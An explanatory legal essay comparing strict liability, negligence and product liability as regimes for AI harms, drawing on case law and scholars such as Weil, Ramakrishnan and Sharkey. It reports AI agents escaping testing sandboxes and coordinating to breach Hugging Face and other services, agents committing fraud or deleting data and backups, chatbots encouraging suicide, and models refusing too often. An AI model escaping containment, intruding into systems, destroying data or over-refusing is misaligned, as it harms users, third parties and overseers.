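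The decision helps victims less when they cannot show what went wrong. Posner could identify a faulty outlet and the kind of inspection that would have caught it. His reasoning is weaker where nobody knows which precaution would have worked, and advocates of strict liability for AI say this is usually the case with advanced models.

### Absolute liability in India

India's Supreme Court went much further than *Rylands*. On December 4, 1985, oleum, a fuming form of sulfuric acid, escaped from a plant in Delhi owned by Shriram Foods and Fertiliser Industries. The leak injured people nearby and reportedly killed a lawyer. A year earlier, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands. M.C. Mehta, a lawyer who already had a case pending against the Delhi plant, asked the court to address compensation as well.

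In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, decided in December 1986, the court declined to be bound by *Rylands*, a rule that English judges had made for a nineteenth-century economy. It held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity owes the community an absolute duty to ensure that the activity harms no one. The duty protects both workers and neighbors, and none of the *Rylands* exceptions apply, so the enterprise cannot escape liability by blaming an act of God or a stranger. The court reasoned that only the enterprise has the resources to discover and guard against the hazards, and that it should treat compensation as a cost of doing business for profit.

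The court also held that larger and more prosperous enterprises should pay more in damages, because a sum that would deter a small firm might not deter a large one. This departs from the usual aim of tort damages, which is to restore what the victim lost. Two people with the same injury could receive different amounts because the company that harmed one of them was richer.

The court announced this rule without ordering Shriram to pay anyone under it, and left the victims to bring their own suits. Indian judges later disagreed about whether the rule was binding. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that it was, in a case about factories that had poisoned the soil and water of a village in Rajasthan.

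### Controlling how much, as well as how carefully

In the Hand formula example, a paint factory would buy a $40,000 cooling system under either negligence or strict liability. But the choice between the rules affects how many accidents happen as well as who pays for them, as Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in 1980. Accidents depend on how carefully a firm does something and on how much of it the firm does, which economists call its activity level. Strict liability controls both care and activity level, while negligence mostly controls care.

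Suppose a firm trucks solvent through a town. Without precautions, each trip causes an average of $300 in accident losses to the people who live there. Precautions cost $50 a trip and reduce the average loss to $100. Since $50 buys a $200 reduction in expected harm, a firm that skips the precautions is negligent. The firm can make up to three trips a week, and each one earns less than the one before:

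| Weekly trip | Profit after precautions | Average harm to townspeople | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | $450 | $100 | $350 |
| Second | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Third | $70 | $100 | −$30 |

Under negligence, the firm takes the precautions and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It makes all three trips because each is profitable. Under strict liability, it still takes the precautions, because spending $50 on them saves it $200 in damages. But it also pays an average of $100 a trip for the remaining accidents, so it cancels the third trip, which would lose $30. Under negligence, the townspeople bear that $100, which is more than the $70 the firm earns from the third trip.

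In principle, a court could call the third trip negligent. Under the second Restatement's commentary, merely carrying on an activity may be negligent if its value does not justify its risk. But the court would have to work out what each trip was worth to the firm, and judges rarely try to do that. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

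The argument is limited because victims also choose their activity levels, and strict liability can weaken their reasons to stay away from danger. Homes and a marshmallow factory had been built closer and closer to PEPCON, and a builder who expects the plant to pay for any explosion has less reason to choose another site. Shavell recognized that neither strict liability nor negligence leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity. Strict liability works best where the injured people could have done little to avoid the harm, as with a pedestrian hit by flying rock.

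The damages also have to match the harm. If a court based them on the firm's wealth, as in *M.C. Mehta*, the trucking firm might expect to pay $250 a trip instead of $100. It would then cancel the second trip too, although that trip does more good than harm. If damages were too low, the firm would make trips that do more harm than good.

The third trip would still cost more than it was worth if every firm in town trucked solvent. Shavell therefore argued in 2018 that courts are wrong to confine strict liability to uncommon activities. American law does confine it this way, so anyone who wants to apply strict liability to AI has to deal with the common-usage test or persuade a court or legislature to change the test.

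### Weil on frontier AI

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against across-the-board strict liability for AI, which it says a growing number of tort scholars support. Weil, Henson and Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School each propose something narrower.

Weil would apply the rule to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. He compares developing them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He defines the abnormally dangerous activity as training and deploying advanced systems whose capabilities and goals their developers poorly understand. A developer would be liable for all foreseeable harms arising from that danger, even if it had followed industry best practices.

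Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, has testers try to break its safeguards, and runs the standard evaluations. After release, someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable under negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The developer did what developers normally do, and a court would not ask whether it should have released the model at all.

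The activity-level argument can be applied to AI. Weil argues that making AI reliably safe is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can take every known precaution and still release something dangerous. It may be more responsible to wait until precautions improve. Under negligence, a developer that has taken the usual care owes nothing, so it has little reason to wait. Under strict liability, it could owe damages for harm caused by an early release.

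He also argues that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and that liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. He responds to the worry that liability would slow innovation by arguing that developers and their customers would still go ahead with systems whose benefits clearly exceed the expected damages. This works best if developers can charge for most of the good their systems do. A model that helps many people who never pay for it might not be released, even though its benefits exceed its harms.

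Liability also requires an identifiable defendant. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that AI harms can probably be traced, though imperfectly, to particular systems and the people who developed and deployed them. He accepts that strict liability would not cover every harm. For example, nobody could bring a tort suit over AI-generated election misinformation, and a developer whose published research led a rival to rush out a dangerous model would not be liable for the harm that model caused. He would add punitive damages to address harms too large for any firm to pay for.

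Tort law is mostly state law, so the proposal also depends on Congress leaving the states free to act. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He was replying to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who feared that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. More than a year later, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) was still calling for legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

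### Henson on dangerous uses

Henson focuses on particular uses of AI, including those of less advanced models. She would apply strict liability where an AI tool is abnormally dangerous in use and injures people or damages land or personal property. Strict liability would not cover someone who lost only money.

Her main example is software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study led by Ziad Obermeyer examined one such tool, which ranked patients by predicted health care costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the tool gave them lower priority than white patients who were no sicker. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

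Henson applies the six factors and concludes that the tool could qualify. Patients who miss out on extra care can become seriously ill or die, and doctors could not have found the bias because they had no access to the data behind it. Her argument is weakest on reasonable care. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed what the tool predicted, the measured bias fell by 84 percent. Henson stresses the 16 percent that remained and the chance that the change had created new problems. But a court following *American Cyanamid* could conclude that better design would have prevented most of the harm, and apply negligence instead of strict liability.

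The common-usage factor is also a problem because the tools are so widespread. Henson replies that patients cannot have accepted a risk they do not know about. For AI, she would prefer to drop the common-usage and location factors and ask whether the harm was unforeseeable even with reasonable care. This change would help plaintiffs, but it departs from both Restatements, and the Third Restatement requires a foreseeable risk.

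Henson would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each nuclear operator buys its own coverage, and if the damages from an accident exceed it, all the operators contribute up to a limit. Henson wants a similar limit for AI companies so that the industry can grow. Weil rejects a cap because he cares most about deterrence. He thinks capping liability makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims.

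### Porcaro on escaped agents

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced models create a risk that care cannot fully remove, because they are becoming better at breaking into computer systems and safeguards will always be imperfect. ("Ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous.) Porcaro wrote it after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and several other services. OpenAI did not realize for nearly a week that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

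Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model and the person or firm using it jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using it. The victim could collect the full amount from either, and the two could then argue over how to split it. He has in mind data breaches and scams as well as physical damage. His rule would cover deployers that Weil's focus on developers might miss, but a developer that published a model for others to host might pay nothing.

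Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. He thinks judges might extend it, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and suggests that state legislatures could act instead. A statute would be a more reliable way to cover stolen data or money, since section 20 covers only physical harm.

Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, goes back to *Rylands* itself in *'Strict liability'*, a November 2026 essay for The Conversation. He suggests that a lawyer could use the doctrine when a company loses control of software that it was supposed to keep in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the outside world. He thinks companies' own warnings about their models, including the risks that Anthropic described when it filed to sell shares to the public in October, would help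 the plaintiff. He also argues that the kind of AI that runs out of control is not in common usage, because most people have no access to it.

The UK Human Rights Blog considers the same analogy under English law. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, up to 1,200 agents were working together through a message board they had made. The blog accepts that such agents meet Blackburn's test of being likely to do mischief if they escape. It still doubts that English judges would create a new form of strict liability for them, because most reported incidents could already support a negligence claim. After the first escapes, a developer would also find it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

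## The case for negligence, with malfunction as evidence of fault

Supporters of a negligence rule think a firm should pay for an accident only if it took an unreasonable risk. Factories, medicines and software help many people who never pay for them, and a firm that must pay for every accident may give up work that does more good than harm. The weakness is that victims have to show what the firm did wrong. Nineteenth-century courts eased that burden by letting juries infer carelessness from certain kinds of accident, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, wants courts to do the same for AI.

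### The boiler at Schuylerville

The Saratoga Paper Company had a mill next to Harvey Losee's buildings in Schuylerville, New York, according to *Losee v. Buchanan* (1868), an early New York Supreme Court ruling in the case. A steam boiler at the mill exploded and landed on Losee's property. He sued the company and two of the men who ran it, Coe Buchanan and Daniel Bullard.

The jury had to consider a leak in the boiler, the engineer's decision to lower the steam pressure from 120 to 110, and a flaw in the metal of the boiler's head. The judge told the jurors that the defendants were not liable for a flaw that no known test would have revealed. The jury found the company negligent but cleared Buchanan and Bullard. Losee argued that the two men should pay anyway, because a boiler landing on his property was a trespass however carefully they had run it.

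Earl, in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), rejected this argument for New York's Commission of Appeals, a temporary court that helped the state's highest court with its backlog. Losee had relied on *Hay v. Cohoes*, in which a canal company had to pay for blasting rock onto a neighbor's house. Earl replied that the company's blasting necessarily threw rock, whereas the mill's boiler had burst by accident.

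He then explained why accidents deserve different treatment. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote, because civilization depends on them. He argued that people who live near them give up the right to compensation for unavoidable damage, but in return share in the general good and may build the same things on their own land. He found that *Rylands* directly conflicted with American law, under which a careful owner did not pay for a burst dam or a spreading fire. He also thought it illogical to make a careful mill owner pay for a neighbor's broken walls when the owner would owe nothing to a person hurt in the same explosion.

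The argument about equal rights is strongest among people who impose similar risks on one another. It fits Schuylerville, where another property owner might well have installed a boiler, better than Henderson, where homeowners would not have stored ammonium perchlorate. The argument about the general good does not depend on similar risks, since people who will never own a factory can still benefit from what factories make.

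### Custom and reasonable care

Negligence would be a weak standard if a firm could defend itself just by doing what its competitors did. Weil fears that AI developers could escape liability this way.

A case about two tugs gives courts a way to demand more. In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a weather bureau forecast broadcast that morning. A second broadcast, at ten that night, predicted stronger winds. The crews of the two tugs missed both broadcasts because their radio receivers did not work. The receivers belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them.

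Only one shipping line equipped its tugs with radio receivers, so the owner could argue that it had followed the usual practice. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable because a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and gave warnings that a tug could not get any other way. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide which precautions are required. He did not strictly need to go that far, because he also found that there was no custom to overrule, since some tugs had receivers and others did not.

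Later courts have followed the broader statement. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), for example, Washington State's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test patients that young.

An AI developer therefore cannot rely on the defense that it ran the same tests as its rivals. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs that a user is suicidal. If this works at a modest cost, a jury could find another developer careless for not doing it. But the decision is less useful to a plaintiff when nobody has invented the precaution that would have prevented the harm, because Hand could point to a device that any tug owner could buy.

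### Inferring carelessness from an accident

A victim may also have no idea which precaution a firm neglected. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's premises in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not say why it fell. The court let him recover anyway, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, and the dealer was in a better position to explain what happened. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself."

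A second English court set out when an accident is itself reasonable evidence of negligence, in a case where bags of sugar fell from a crane onto a man passing a dock warehouse. The defendant or its employees must have been managing whatever caused the accident, the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen when people take proper care, and the defendant must have offered no explanation.

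In *Rose v. Stephens & Condit Transportation Co.* (1882), Wallace, a federal judge in New York, applied this test to a boiler that exploded on a vessel and injured the plaintiff. The defendant's employees were in charge of the boiler at the time. The defendant argued that a jury could infer negligence only where the two sides had a contract, as a railroad has with its passengers. Wallace disagreed. He wrote that the inference came from the nature of the accident, and that boilers do not usually explode if they are in safe condition and properly managed. His ruling made the inference available to third parties, who have no contract with the firm that injures them.

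California's highest court allowed the same inference in *Judson v. Giant Powder Co.* (1895), after nitroglycerine exploded in a dynamite factory and destroyed neighboring property. Judges also expected more care from people who ran more dangerous machinery. In *Jones v. Yeager* (1872), a federal court in Missouri held that the owner of steam-powered machinery owed employees reasonable care in proportion to the danger.

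Courts differ on how much weight to give the inference. In *Rose*, the jury could infer negligence but did not have to. In *Mullen v. St. John*, a New York case about an empty building that collapsed onto a sidewalk, the court presumed negligence and required the owner to disprove it. Either way, a defendant can win with good evidence of care.

Negligence would have been harder to infer from the explosion at PEPCON. The company controlled the ammonium perchlorate, but Southwest Gas controlled the gas main that may have started the fire. Judges knew from long experience that well-kept boilers seldom exploded, but the United States had only two ammonium perchlorate plants, so a court would have had little basis for deciding what ordinarily happened at a careful one.

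### Benefits that a firm cannot charge for

The economic case for negligence is a modern version of the argument about the general good. In the earlier example of the firm that trucks solvent through a town, the third weekly trip earns the firm $70 and causes an average of $100 in harm. Suppose that trip also saves local people $50 that the firm can't charge for. The trip is now worth $120, which is more than the harm it causes, so it should go ahead. Under strict liability the firm would still cancel it, because it would earn $70 and pay $100. Under negligence the firm would take its precautions and make the trip.

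Economists call the $50 an external benefit. Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose AI models are likely to produce many such benefits, as computers and the internet have. In *Powell v Fall*, Bramwell said that a machine should stop running if its earnings cannot cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan replies that this rule can drive out things worth having, and thinks it has probably driven out some vaccines.

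He worries as much about what a model does after its release as about whether a developer releases it. His medical examples make the point:

- A chatbot that helps doctors or patients suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. A developer that had to pay in every such case might not offer the service, even if it saved many more patients than it harmed.
- A developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. If it must pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified, its own interest is much closer to the public's.

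He applies the same reasoning outside medicine. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft because its model taught programming effectively.

Gringras, who ran the IatroBench study of medical chatbots, argues that a developer could be liable for withholding medical information, since anyone who undertakes to help another person must do so with reasonable care. If courts agreed, negligence law would discourage excessive caution as well as reckless answers.

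The argument from external benefits is stronger for free services and for benefits that reach people other than the user, because chatbot subscribers pay for part of what they gain. It also depends on how these benefits compare with the harm that victims would bear without compensation when developers had taken care. Both are hard to measure for a technology with so many uses.

### The proposal to subsidize the benefits

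Shavell and Weil accept that some activities have external benefits, but they would keep strict liability so that firms pay for the harm they cause, and have the government pay firms for the good they do. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that help people who do not pay for them. In principle, a firm would then take account of all the harms and benefits of its activity.

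Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right payments for a technology with such varied and unpredictable uses. He also argues that a developer with a large general subsidy would still have its model refuse risky requests, because it would still lose money on each one it answered.

In the trucking example, a grant of $10,000 a year would not persuade the firm to make the third trip, because it could take the grant and still avoid a $30 loss by canceling. Only a payment of more than $30 for making that trip would change its decision. A government might pay for each vaccine dose, but it could hardly set a payment for each type of chatbot answer. Shavell and Weil have the better policy in theory, but a judge cannot create the subsidy and must choose a liability rule without it.

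Negligence liability can also discourage useful services, because juries make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive even for defendants that win. Ramakrishnan would have judges dismiss weak claims early, sometimes by ruling that developers owe no duty in a certain type of case. He concedes that judges might strike the wrong balance.

### When no precaution would have helped

Weil and Porcaro doubt that care can make advanced AI reliably safe. Weil objects that if an AI agent harms someone in a way nobody could have predicted or prevented, a court cannot name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take.

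Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the British case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a ball that flew out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk.

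Courts ignore some choices about whether to do something risky at all, such as taking a longer drive for the scenery. Ramakrishnan thinks this is because society accepts the risks of ordinary driving, and he does not believe it accepts the release of dangerous AI in the same way. He found no case in which a developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers he studied said they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted releasing a model it could not make safe would risk punitive damages.

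This answers the claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model, but it does not help every victim. The drug in the *Lance* rule is too dangerous for any patient, whereas an advanced AI model may be useful to millions of people and disastrous for a few. In the Hand formula, the burden of not releasing the model (B) includes everything those millions would lose. A jury could reasonably decide that the release was justified, and the few would then bear losses that strict liability would have compensated. The pleadings are weak evidence of whether such a defense would succeed, since few of these cases exist and a developer will prefer to say that it was careful.

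### Losses that negligence law does not cover

Some victims could prove carelessness and still recover nothing, such as the customer in Ramakrishnan's example who loses only money when an AI sales agent commits fraud. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared. New York's highest court denied the claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. The customer has no such relationship with the AI agent's developer either.

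Emotional harm is almost as hard to recover for. A plaintiff can usually do so only in narrow circumstances, such as witnessing the death of a close relative or being in danger of physical injury. Ramakrishnan concludes that if a carelessly tested chatbot had sexualized conversations with a child, causing severe distress but no physical injury, the developer would not be liable to the child under existing negligence law.

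He does not want a general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss, because it would cover too much. Under such a duty, users who grieved when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in 2025 might have been able to sue, and a programming teacher might be liable for fraud that a student later committed online.

His narrower duty would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The sales agent's developer would be liable if it had carelessly failed to test for a tendency to defraud people, but not if it had tested properly and taken other reasonable precautions.

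Ramakrishnan thinks judges could adopt this duty without a statute. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior, and judges have created torts before, such as those protecting privacy. He also cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court upheld a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded a third party. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. A developer is more closely connected to its agent than a bank is to an employee, because it made the agent. The developer could reply that the bank had warning signs about one particular employee, while tests showing that AI models sometimes deceive people are a much less specific warning.

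The duty might also need to cover intrusions that do no damage. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database, where the company's only loss is the cost of investigating and protecting itself. Tort law offers no compensation for that cost, though a federal computer crime statute might forbid the intrusions if a person committed them. A court could use the statute to define what developers must guard against. Hugging Face could need a rule like this if it sued OpenAI over the July 2026 breach and its losses were of the same kind.

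Another way to fill the gap is to treat developers like employers, who are liable for torts their employees commit at work. Ramakrishnan opposes this because a court would have to judge the model's conduct when it should be judging the developer's. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. A court might call the model negligent if it made up the answer. But if it relied on a bad database the developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, even though the developer's carelessness caused the poisoning.

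### Malfunction as evidence of fault

Ramakrishnan's other main proposal, a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, would make carelessness easier to prove. A plaintiff who showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the question of carelessness to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence on that point. The jury could find the developer careless but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose on that question unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff would still have to show that the model caused the injury.

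This is *res ipsa loquitur* with a test other than control. Control is a poor guide for AI because a developer can have full control of a model whether or not the developer was careful. The third Restatement has a more flexible version, which applies when an accident is of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by a class of people or firms that includes the defendant. Ramakrishnan would make this more specific by defining a malfunction. It could be behavior that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, that violates the clear safety expectations of users or third parties, or that the developer specifically intended to prevent. Courts could also begin without a definition, as they once did with product defects.

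A chatbot has malfunctioned if it encourages a user to commit suicide or supports a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. Ramakrishnan argues that in cases this serious, the developer probably either skipped a test that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis is not a malfunction, so the patient would have to prove carelessness in the usual way. Treating malfunction as evidence of fault would therefore help victims of the worst failures without making developers pay for every error in a useful service.

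Treating a malfunction as evidence of fault would also help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert. Many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, and may still own shares in those companies. Independent testers depend on the same companies for access to the models.

Making fault easier to prove could give plaintiffs less reason to investigate what a company did, and their discoveries can warn the public and embarrass the company into changing. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to keep investigating because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

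A malfunction is good evidence of carelessness only if careful developers have far fewer malfunctions than careless ones. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and each careless developer has a 10 percent chance of a serious malfunction in a year. If the chance for a careful developer is 1 percent, about 91 percent of malfunctions will come from careless developers. If it is 8 percent, only about 56 percent will, and a jury that infers carelessness from a malfunction will be wrong about 44 percent of the time. Boilers were like the first case, but advanced models may be closer to the second if Weil is right that developers do not know how to make them safe.

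Ramakrishnan has considered a stricter rule, under which developers would pay for malfunctions even if they had been careful. He prefers an inference of negligence partly because he thinks it would encourage more care where the damages could bankrupt a developer. The Berkman Klein Center's profile *Ketan Ramakrishnan* lists him as associate reporter of the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, so he may have some influence over what courts do.

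The doctrine could apply to an agent that escapes during testing and breaks into another company's systems, since a person who did that would usually be committing a crime. The injured company could get its case to a jury without knowing how the agent got out, if the court recognized a duty that covered the company's losses. The developer could then present its containment measures and test results. If the jury found its precautions reasonable, the injured company would recover nothing.

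## The case for treating an AI system as a defective product

A worker who loses a hand in a machine usually cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces the lawsuit, but can still sue the machine's manufacturer. This product liability claim depends on whether the machine was defective. People who want to treat AI systems as products hope that victims could win in the same way, by showing what the system did without having to show what its developer did wrong.

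### The meat grinder without a guard

In 1993 Luis Liriano, who was 17 and had worked at a New York grocery store for a week, lost his hand in the store's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a safety guard, but someone had removed the guard while the store owned the machine.

A design-defect claim compares the machine as sold with a safer version the maker could have sold instead, such as a meat grinder that will not run without its guard. The maker can answer that it sold a safe machine and the employer made it dangerous. New York's highest court accepted this defense in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), where an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine to mold beads onto a nylon cord. The court held that a maker is not liable when someone substantially alters a safe product after the sale and the alteration causes the injury.

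The trial judge dismissed all of Liriano's claims except one, that Hobart should have warned people not to use the grinder without its guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may owe such a warning even when a later alteration to the product rules out a claim that its design was defective. Hobart had learned that many buyers removed the guards, and it began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962, the year after it sold this one. The jury put most of the blame on the store, but its verdict against Hobart stood.

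An AI developer could use Hobart's defense if a customer switched off the prompts that make an agent ask before it acts. But if the developer knew that customers often did this, a court might still expect it to warn them.

### Three kinds of defect

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American courts came to recognize three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, such as a hairline fracture that makes a soda bottle explode.
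- A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint itself, which makes every copy unreasonably dangerous.
- A failure to warn leaves users ignorant of a risk that is not obvious.

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the risks of the design against its benefits. The third Restatement's 1998 volume on products also requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted that requirement, but that most apply some form of risk-utility test to designs and ask whether warnings were reasonable.

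Only liability for manufacturing defects is truly strict. A bottler that inspected every bottle must still pay for the harm caused by one that exploded, because that bottle was not what the bottler meant to sell. A jury judging a design has to consider whether a safer one was feasible and worth its cost, much as it would judge a precaution under the Hand formula. In principle, the maker's care is irrelevant under the consumer-expectation test, but that test works poorly when ordinary people have no clear idea how safe a complicated product should be.

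The risk-utility test can still be easier on victims than negligence. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard jury instruction, under which the victim has to prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### An agent that deletes a company's records

Suppose a wholesaler tells an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from its sales records. The agent deletes three years of invoices and then deletes the backups.

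The wholesaler would have a manufacturing-defect claim if the developer's server had loaded a corrupted copy of the model, so that the agent differed from the one the developer meant to supply. The developer would be liable no matter how carefully it had checked its servers. Such cases will probably be rare, since copies of software are normally identical, so a model that behaves badly usually does so in every copy.

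A design claim is more promising. Under the consumer-expectation test, the wholesaler would argue that nobody expects an agent to destroy backups while it tidies a list. Under the risk-utility test, it might propose a prompt that asks for confirmation before any permanent deletion. Suppose that each year the prompt would cost users $2 million in lost time and prevent 100 accidents that cost an average of $50,000 each. The prompt would save $5 million, so leaving it out makes the design defective. If it would prevent only 20 accidents, it would save $1 million, and the wholesaler would lose unless it could suggest a better safeguard.

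To prove a failure to warn, the wholesaler would have to show that the developer knew, or should have known, that the agent sometimes deleted backups, and that a warning would have made a difference. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often presume that people heed warnings, which makes the second point easier to prove.

Even if the defect is clear, the wholesaler might recover nothing. Product liability covers harm to people and property, and a court might treat the lost invoices as a purely financial loss governed by the contract between the two companies.

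Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks contracts may be the best way to divide most AI risks. He imagines AI systems negotiating the terms for each use, so that a developer might promise a florist more protection than a hospital, and in return would be immune from tort claims. The wholesaler could bargain for such a promise, but a stranger injured by its agent could not. Ball suggests that the contracts could compensate third parties, but the stranger would have no say in the amount. He accepts that contracts alone would not deal with catastrophes.

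### Sharkey's argument from mass production

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, sees AI as the latest in a series of technologies that forced courts to rethink who could sue. Nineteenth-century courts mostly limited product claims to people who had a contract with the seller. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, New York's highest court abandoned that limit because a badly made car could injure anyone who used it. Strict liability followed in the mid-twentieth century, when mass production exposed many people to risks from manufacturing processes they could not inspect.

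Sharkey also argues that lawsuits produce information. Clinical trials cannot reveal every side effect of a drug, because many more people take it after it goes on sale. The threat of a lawsuit gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking, and regulators can then act on what it finds. She wants AI to be subject to both safety review before release and lawsuits afterward.

Ramakrishnan fears that liability can instead discourage testing. A developer that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Drug companies have the same incentive not to test, but regulators require them to. AI developers have no comparable regulator, so Sharkey's argument is much stronger for her preferred combination of lawsuits and regulation than for lawsuits alone.

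Sharkey's argument also depends on AI being a product. Courts have traditionally distinguished products from services and from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court dismissed product liability claims by people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the book's contents were thought and expression. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey mentions a person who was hospitalized after an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and she doubts that liability should depend on whether the system's output looks more like a chart or a book.

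She would ask instead whether the reasons for product liability apply, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. ChatGPT would probably qualify because everyone starts from the same system. An agent fine-tuned to imitate one law firm's work might be closer to a service. As a simpler alternative, she suggests holding liable whichever party could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

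### The *Garcia* ruling

The first major test involving a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, before the parties settled, a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

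The distinction avoids the problem of the mushroom book, but it may be hard to apply when a model's words cause the harm. A missing age check is plainly part of the app, whereas a tendency to flatter a delusional user comes from training but appears only in conversation. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* raises the further difficulty that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful as it takes in new data.

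Other courts, none of them bound by *Garcia*, have disagreed about whether software is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, a Missouri appeals court ruled in 2025 that the Lyft app was a product. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products, while a federal judge in the same state held that some of their features could be.

### The European directive

The European Union has legislated that software, including AI, is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026. It covers software whether the maker supplies it on a device or over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

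The directive does most for victims on proof. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

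A court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal, but his would only allow a jury to infer carelessness, while the European rule requires a court to presume a defect.

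The directive would not help the wholesaler. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot recover for data used for professional purposes. A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defense. The defense could matter for advanced models, because developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

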